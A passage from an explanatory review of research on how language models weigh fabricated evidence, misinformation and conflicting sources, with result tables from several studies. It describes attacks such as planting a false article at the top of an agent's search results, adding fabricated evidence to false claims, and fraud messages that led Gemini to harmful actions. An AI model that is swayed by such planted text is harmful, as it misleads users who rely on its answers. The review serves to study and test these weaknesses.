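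The researchers then added fabricated evidence to real misinformation from 16 existing datasets. The table shows average belief for the four models tested on both.

| Model | Hard invented claims, no evidence | Hard invented claims, with evidence | Real misinformation, no evidence | Real misinformation, with evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1.94 | 3.91 | 1.65 | 3.14 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 2.39 | 4.07 | 1.99 | 3.40 |
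| Qwen2.5-72B | 2.56 | 3.85 | 1.92 | 3.20 |
| Qwen-Turbo | 2.03 | 4.05 | 1.41 | 3.12 |

To calculate accuracy, the researchers counted a rating of 3 or lower as recognising that a claim was false. On the hard invented claims, accuracy fell by 43.8 to 82.5 percent, depending on the model. These are relative drops, so a fall from 90 to 45 percent accuracy counts as a 50 percent drop.

On real misinformation, average belief rose by 87.3 percent. This percentage overstates the change because the scale starts at 1, not 0. GPT-5 moved from 1.65 to 3.14, a little under half the remaining distance to full belief, and ended near the midpoint. Its ratings varied widely, so it must have accepted some claims and rejected others.

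The models ended up believing the real claims less than the hard invented ones. They may have remembered refutations of the real claims, or the invented ones may have been more plausible because they followed true articles closely.

Simple supporting comments raised GPT-5's belief in real misinformation only from 1.65 to 1.83, and lowered its belief in the hard invented claims from 1.94 to 1.72. Stronger evidence had much more effect, so the models were not just agreeing with any supporting text.

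However, a higher rating isn't always a mistake. Two misinformation experts rated the credibility of a sample of the stronger evidence at 3.79 out of 5 on average. A person who read several credible reports and couldn't look anything up might reasonably become less sure that a claim was false. The question in the prompt, whether the model believed the claim "based on the provided evidence", is also partly about what the evidence supports.

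All the claims in the study were false, so a model that doubted everything would have had a perfect score. The same problem makes it hard to evaluate the researchers' remedy, a warning that describes the apparent intent behind the evidence. With warnings written by GPT-4.1, GPT-5's average belief in the hard claims fell from 3.91 to 2.81, which could reflect better judgment or general suspicion. When Kanaan and colleagues warned Gemini about fraud, its rate of harmful actions fell from 29 to 7 percent, but the rate at which it acted on genuine notices also fell, from 89 to 48 percent.

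Wan and colleagues also tested whether the evidence changed the models' advice. They wrote 800 everyday questions, such as whether to get vaccinated, based on claims that GPT-5 had rejected at first and accepted after seeing the evidence. GPT-5's advice changed in 29 percent of cases and Qwen2.5-72B's in 37.6 percent. GPT-5's rating had changed on all of these claims, so its advice was much more stable than its ratings.

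### Health claims

In the same study, models were harder to convince of false health claims than of false sports claims. When GPT-5 was given evidence, its belief in the hard claims rose from 1.67 to 3.21 for health and from 2.17 to 4.08 for sports. Wan and colleagues suggest, but didn't test, that developers train models more strictly against health misinformation. Models may also know more about vaccines than about the details of a particular match.

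Kanaan and colleagues found no such advantage in their archive. Llama 3.1 8B rated real health news 2.15 points above false health claims, compared with a gap of 2.18 across all topics. For Gemma 2 27B, the gap was 2.24 for health and 2.09 across all topics.

These claims are meant for a general audience. An assistant that reads a patient's records faces a different problem, since a wrong dose may appear in an otherwise accurate document. The altered drug doses in *ClashEval* are closer to this case, but the researchers introduced those errors themselves. Real documents would also contain errors that no one has noticed, and a tester would need a clinician to find them.

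### Fact-checks in the evidence

A fact-check can contaminate a test by appearing in the model's training data or in the passage the model is given. In DRUID, each claim comes with the fact-checker's own summary, and the web search often finds other articles published after the claim. These passages may state the verdict outright, so a model can follow them by reading a correction accurately, without weighing evidence about an unsettled claim.

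This is realistic for an old myth, because someone who searches for the Great Wall claim today will also find the corrections. But when a rumour first starts, no correction exists. To reproduce that situation, a tester could use only claims that began to circulate after the model's training ended, and only passages published before the fact-check. The collection would need constant updating, like the questions about changing facts.

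### Disputed verdicts

Testers who invent a falsehood know what is true, but with real claims someone has to decide, and people disagree. Agreement among the people who annotated DRUID's passages was 0.71 overall, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. It was 0.80 for claims from the fact-checking site Factly but only 0.50 for those from FactCheckNI, which covers Northern Ireland. All the annotators were British, Irish or American, so unfamiliarity with the place probably doesn't explain the low figure.

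Wan and colleagues had GPT-4.1 confirm that their real misinformation was false. This saves labour, but any mistake GPT-4.1 made would end up in the answer key. Some claims, like the disputable questions in *DYNAMICQA*, have no single correct verdict, so a low rate of following a passage on them counts as neither success nor failure.

### Why a model gives in

Real passages also make it hard to tell what changed a model's answer, because a fact-check differs from a blog post in length, tone, source, date and number of arguments at once. The correlations in DRUID can suggest which of these differences matter but, as Hagström and colleagues point out, don't establish causes.

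A tester can recover some control by editing real or realistic text one feature at a time. Kanaan and colleagues added spelling mistakes, urgent wording and other signs of fraud to 395 false notices and messages, keeping the claims and requests the same. The models' credibility ratings fell by 0.96 points on average, but harmful actions fell by only 4.8 percentage points. Since nothing else had changed, the signs of fraud caused both effects. A tester could study a myth the same way, by giving a model an article on the Great Wall with and without the argument about its length to see whether the argument or the bare claim changes the answer.

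## Several sources of uneven quality

A search for the Great Wall claim returns some results that repeat the myth and others that correct it. A model that reads them can weigh the documents against one another as well as against its memory.

Suppose someone asks when a bridge opened, and the search returns four pages. Three travel blogs at the top give 1931, and the city archive in last place gives 1934. Either year follows the context, so the context-following rate can't distinguish between the two answers. An answer of 1931 could reflect the number of pages that give it, a preference for the first page or a year already in the model's memory. An answer of 1934 could reflect the archive's reliability, a preference for the last page or a correct memory of the year. The tester also has to decide whether a good answer picks one year or reports the disagreement.

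### Contradictions within Wikipedia

Hou, Pascale and colleagues (2024) built *WikiContradict* from conflicts in which neither source is better. Wikipedia's editors tag articles that contradict themselves or each other. The team checked 261 of these tags, judged 130 valid, and wrote 253 questions, each with two passages that give different answers. One question is about how many monks know the secret recipe for Chartreuse, a French liqueur, and the passages give the answers three and two. In 36 percent of the questions, the reader has to infer the conflict. For example, one passage gives the number of survivors of the *Lusitania*, while the other gives only the number aboard and the number who died.

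A correct response gives both answers, makes clear that they conflict and prefers neither. A response that gives only one answer, or gives both and favours one, counts as partially correct. The researchers marked five models' responses to 48 of the questions by hand. The table shows the share that were fully correct.

| Model | Two passages, no further instruction | Told to consider contradictions |
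|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 2.1% | 20.8% |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 4.2% | 14.6% |
| Llama 2 70B | 4.2% | 22.9% |
| Llama 3 70B | 10.4% | 43.8% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 6.3% | 10.4% |

Most of the other responses were partially correct, usually because the model relied on one passage and ignored the other. With the instruction, Llama 3's score rose from 13.3 to 60.0 percent on plainly stated conflicts, but only from 5.9 to 17.6 percent on conflicts that required reasoning.

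The models were better at finding a contradiction when asked to look for one. GPT-4 found the contradiction and gave a reasonable explanation about 88 percent of the time. But when the researchers edited the passages to agree, GPT-4 confirmed that they did only 44 percent of the time and made up a conflict the rest of the time. A prompt that asks for contradictions would therefore raise many false alarms on consistent documents.

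Hou and colleagues also swapped the order of the passages, got similar scores and concluded that there was no position bias. But a response based on one passage gets the same score whichever passage it used, so a model that always repeated the first one would score the same in both orders. The test also doesn't control for memory. Even without any passage, the models gave at least one of the two answers 37.5 to 60.4 percent of the time.

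### Contested questions

Some disagreements on the web are real disputes rather than editing mistakes. Wan, Wallace and Klein (2024), in *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?*, had GPT-4 write yes/no questions on which websites disagree, such as whether aspartame causes cancer. They searched Google for an affirmative and a negative version of each question and extracted the most relevant passage from each page. The Llama 2 Chat version of their dataset, ConflictingQA, has 238 questions and 2,208 passages.

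The model reads one passage that supports "yes" and one that supports "no", then answers. A passage's win rate is the share of pairings in which the model's answer agrees with it. The researchers paired each passage with at least five opposing ones, in both orders, so neither the number of passages nor their position could explain the result. They also told the models to use only the text, which should reduce the influence of memory, although *Task Matters* found that such instructions work imperfectly.

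For every model except GPT-4, passages closer in meaning to the question won much more often. Ease of reading made no difference. The researchers then edited the "yes" passages and compared the effects with that of adding "Thanks for reading!" at the end. Adding scientific references or making the tone more objective left the win rate about the same or lowered it. Adding an opening line to introduce the text as being about the question raised the win rate substantially, although it added no evidence.

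Preferring the more relevant passage is often sensible. For example, on the question of whether coral snakes live in Africa, one passage describes the species found there and another describes only those in the southern United States, so the two don't really disagree. The models also couldn't see the web address or publication date, which a person would use to judge a page. Wan and colleagues base their comparison with people on earlier research into how people judge websites, and didn't give people the same passages. The questions have no agreed answer, so the win rate measures which passages sway the model but not whether they should.

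### Settled questions with conflicting search results

*Open Domain Question Answering with Conflicting Contexts* (Liu, Ning and colleagues, 2024) used questions that earlier annotators had labelled unambiguous. The researchers collected up to ten Google results for each question and asked a crowd worker whether the results gave different answers. About a quarter of the questions had conflicting answers. For the release date of Kendrick Lamar's first album, the results suggested a day in 2011, a day in 2003 and the end of the 2010s.

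In this dataset, called QACC, a good answer is the one the worker judged correct. The table shows how often three models' answers matched that answer exactly when the prompt included all the results and one worked example.

| Model | Results agreed | Results conflicted |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 54.1% | 42.5% |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 53.1% | 35.8% |
| Phi-3 Medium | 52.0% | 42.5% |

The conflicts may not explain the whole drop. Questions beginning with "how" had conflicting results almost 40 percent of the time, compared with about 20 percent for "who" questions, but answers to "how" questions also tend to be more complex and so harder to match exactly.

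A more serious problem is how the workers chose the correct answer. Their most common reason was that most of the results supported it. A model that only counted results would often agree with a worker who did the same, and so appear to have good judgement. But telling the models to take a majority vote changed their scores on conflicting questions by only about 2 points, up for Claude and Phi-3 and down for GPT-4o mini. One reason may be that only 29 percent of these questions had an answer supported by at least half of the results.

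Restricting the results to trusted websites didn't help either. GPT-4o mini's word-overlap score fell from 59.3 to 57.5 on conflicting questions and from 70.1 to 63.6 on the others. The filter may have removed pages that contained the answer, so the source of a page may still matter.

### Invented facts from invented sources

Real web pages differ in so many ways that it is hard to tell why a model preferred one of them. *Whose Facts Win?* (Schuster, Gautam and Markert, 2026) removes almost every difference except the name of the source. The paper takes descriptions of fictional people, buildings, companies and events and changes one detail at a time, such as a date of birth or a budget, to make 7,440 pairs of tables that differ in one plausible value. The models have no remembered answer to use, as with the Zogloxians in the reading tests.

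The researchers attributed the tables to invented government agencies, newspapers, private individuals and social media accounts. They then had 13 open-weight models, with 3 to 72 billion parameters, choose between the two values. Their measure of source preference compares the probability of choosing table A's value with and without the sources:

SP = P(A | tables with sources) − P(A | tables without sources)

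In an invented example, a model chooses A's value with 50 percent probability when neither table has a source. The probability rises to 62 percent when A comes from a civil registry and B from a social media account. The source preference is 0.12, or 12 percentage points, in favour of the registry. Each pair appeared in both orders, so a general preference for the first table would cancel out.

All 13 models preferred a table with a source to one without. Eleven preferred both government agencies and newspapers to individuals and social media accounts, and government ranked first overall. Models also favoured newspapers with higher circulation and accounts with more followers, while academic titles, age and gender had little effect.

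The team then tested whether a majority could outweigh this preference, by setting one government agency against social media accounts in three ways.

| Social media side | Average shift from the original preference | Side the models favoured |
|---|---|---|
| Two accounts, each with its own copy of the table | 33.9 points | Social media |
| Two accounts named above a single table | 6.2 points | Government |
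| One account, with its table shown twice | 30.0 points | Social media |

A reader who counted sources would weigh the two accounts the same whether their table appeared once or twice, and would give no extra weight to an account that repeated itself. The models responded mainly to how often the text appeared. An instruction to ignore simple repetition weakened this effect but usually didn't restore the original ranking.

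In *Record Grouping Controls Evidence Weight in Language Models*, Liu, Zhou and Wang (2026) found a similar effect with real text, including passages from ConflictingQA. They showed models the same 160 words from one document as either one record or four. Splitting the text raised the probability of the answer it supported, relative to the opposite answer, by 10 to 33 percentage points in four small open models. A search system that cuts long pages into pieces could therefore give a long page more influence than a short one with equally good evidence.

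Schuster and colleagues' design isolates the effect of a source's label and shows that repetition can override it. It doesn't show whether the models judge quality well, since neither value is true and the agencies have no record of being right. When the tables had no sources, the models had no basis for choosing between them, yet only one of the 13 models gave "Can't be answered" a probability above 50 percent when the researchers offered it as an option.

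### A false article at the top of the results

*Synthetic Web* (Shah and Ozgur, 2026) tested agents, which are models that can search and open pages on their own before answering. GPT-5 generated four fictional worlds with 15,476 articles on 77 websites, 43 percent of which were unreliable by design. The researchers wrote questions with known answers and removed those that GPT-5 could answer without searching in at least two of four attempts, which left 587 questions.

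Each search returned ten titles with short extracts, and an agent could search and read for up to 100 rounds. In the adversarial version, the researchers placed one false article, written for the question's topic, at the top of the first search's results. They left the rest of the collection unchanged, and it usually included several independent articles that supported the true answer.

| Model | Normal search | False article first |
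|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 65.1% | 18.2% |
| o3 | 48.4% | 16.7% |
| o1 | 39.0% | 8.4% |
| GPT-4o | 27.2% | 3.8% |

Two smaller models, o4-mini and o1-mini, failed almost every question in both versions. GPT-5 averaged 6.45 search and reading calls in the normal version and 6.61 in the adversarial one, so it did little extra research when the sources disagreed. The models' stated confidence stayed high. People who used the same search tool answered 98 percent of the questions correctly in the normal version and 93 percent in the adversarial one. This was a small sample from one world, but it shows that the questions were answerable.

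These results need not conflict with the finding that models follow repeated text, even though the truth appeared more often than the falsehood here. An agent sees only what it retrieves, and after a few calls it may have read the false article in full and only short extracts of the others.

Shah and Ozgur suspect that the models put too much trust in the first result, but they didn't test the article in other positions. The models may also have followed the false article because it fits the question unusually well, since its writer had the topic in mind. Relevance had a strong influence in ConflictingQA, where position could not have caused the effect. Placing the false article fifth, or a true article first, would help separate these explanations.

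### Six kinds of disagreement

*Large Language Models in Resolving Contextual Knowledge Conflicts* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) defines a good answer differently for different kinds of conflict. Its collection has 5,781 items, about 70 percent of them taken unchanged from existing datasets. Three kinds of conflict have one correct answer: misinformation, facts that change over time, and chains of reasoning that lead to different conclusions. The other three call for a balanced summary: differing opinions, answers at different levels of detail, and documents about different people or things with the same name.

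The table shows accuracy on the items with one correct answer for six of the seven models.

| Model | Misinformation | Change over time | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 61.5% | 68.0% | 43.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 54.6% | 61.9% | 44.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 38.6% | 65.7% | 42.4% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 51.4% | 64.5% | 44.1% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 46.0% | 49.7% | 38.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 27.5% | 19.5% | 24.8% |

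The misinformation scores are hard to interpret as a measure of judgement. For one part of the set, the team took scientific claims with real evidence and had GPT-5 write opposing evidence in the same style, with the same number of statements. Without differences in style or number of statements as clues, a reader who doesn't already know the science has little to go on, so a high score may depend mostly on memory.

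For the summaries, the team estimated each document's contribution to the response. They used a small separate model to calculate how much more probable the response became when that document was present, averaged over all combinations of the other documents. They converted the contributions into shares and measured how unequal the shares were, on a scale from 0 (equal) to 100. With two documents, the score is the difference between the shares, so shares of 70 and 30 percent give 40. The models scored between about 20 and 42.

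Llama 3.1 8B drew 69 percent of its response from the first document when the documents described different people or things with the same name. These items had about three documents on average, so an even share would be around 34 percent. When the documents gave differing opinions, the first document's share was 35 percent, compared with an even share of about 22 percent. Yang and colleagues report that all seven models favoured the first document and that shuffling the order didn't remove this preference.

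The researchers also trained probes to detect conflict from the models' activations, which worked well for most kinds of conflict. They conclude that models often represent a conflict internally that their answers fail to resolve. But they made many of the conflict-free prompts by removing the conflicting documents, so a probe could partly be detecting that a prompt is shorter. Their other experiment, which shifted Llama 3.1 8B's activations towards the average of its activations on each document alone, is more informative. The model's accuracy on changing facts rose from 19.5 to 38.7 percent, which suggests that uneven use of the documents caused some of its errors.

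### What could pass for judgement

A model can choose the better source for reasons unrelated to quality. The table shows how each test handles those reasons.

| Test | Number of documents | Position | Memory | Does the right answer depend on source quality? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *WikiContradict* | Equal | Swapped, but the marks can't show an effect | Not controlled | No, the sources are equal |
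| ConflictingQA | Equal | Balanced | Reduced by instruction | No agreed answer |
| QACC | Not controlled | Not controlled | Not controlled | Partly, though workers often followed the majority |
| *Whose Facts Win?* | Varied separately | Balanced | Removed | No true answer |
| *Synthetic Web* | More for the truth | False article always first | Mostly removed | Yes |
| Yang and colleagues, misinformation | Equal in part of the set | Not varied separately | Not controlled | Yes, but the text gives few clues |

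The lack of control for memory matters most in the tests with real questions. Xie and colleagues found that a passage supporting a model's own answer makes the model more likely to keep that answer over a competing one. *When Abundance Conceals Weakness* (2026), a study of models that read conflicting sources in two languages, found that accuracy was highest when the model's memory was correct in both languages. A model can therefore seem to pick reliable documents when it is only picking those that match its memory. Tests using DRUID's fact-checked claims have the same problem unless the tester checks the model's prior answers.

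*Trust, but Don't Verify* (2026) varies credibility and agreement independently. A model reads a group conversation in which four sources give numerical estimates, and then gives its own. The researchers change how credible one source's message looks and, separately, how many of the others share its position. They calculate:

SPI = (model's estimate − average of the opposing sources) / (chosen source's estimate − average of the opposing sources)

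If the opposing sources average 100, the chosen source says 140 and the model answers 110, the index is 0.25, because the answer is a quarter of the way from the average to the chosen source. This separates the effect of credible presentation from the effect of the number of sources, but a credible-looking message can still be wrong.

To test whether a model can judge the quality of its sources, the prompt would have to contain evidence of how reliable each one is. Suppose it includes ten past reports from each of two fictional newspapers, along with the facts needed to check them, and one paper was right nine times and the other six. The papers disagree on a new question with only two possible answers. If their errors are independent, the odds are 6 to 1 in favour of the more accurate paper. Reprinting the weaker paper's story should leave those odds unchanged. A third paper that was also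 right six times in ten, and that independently reached the same answer as the weaker paper, would lower them to 4 to 1. The tester could then change the order of the reports, the papers' names and the number of copies, and check whether the model's answers follow the odds.
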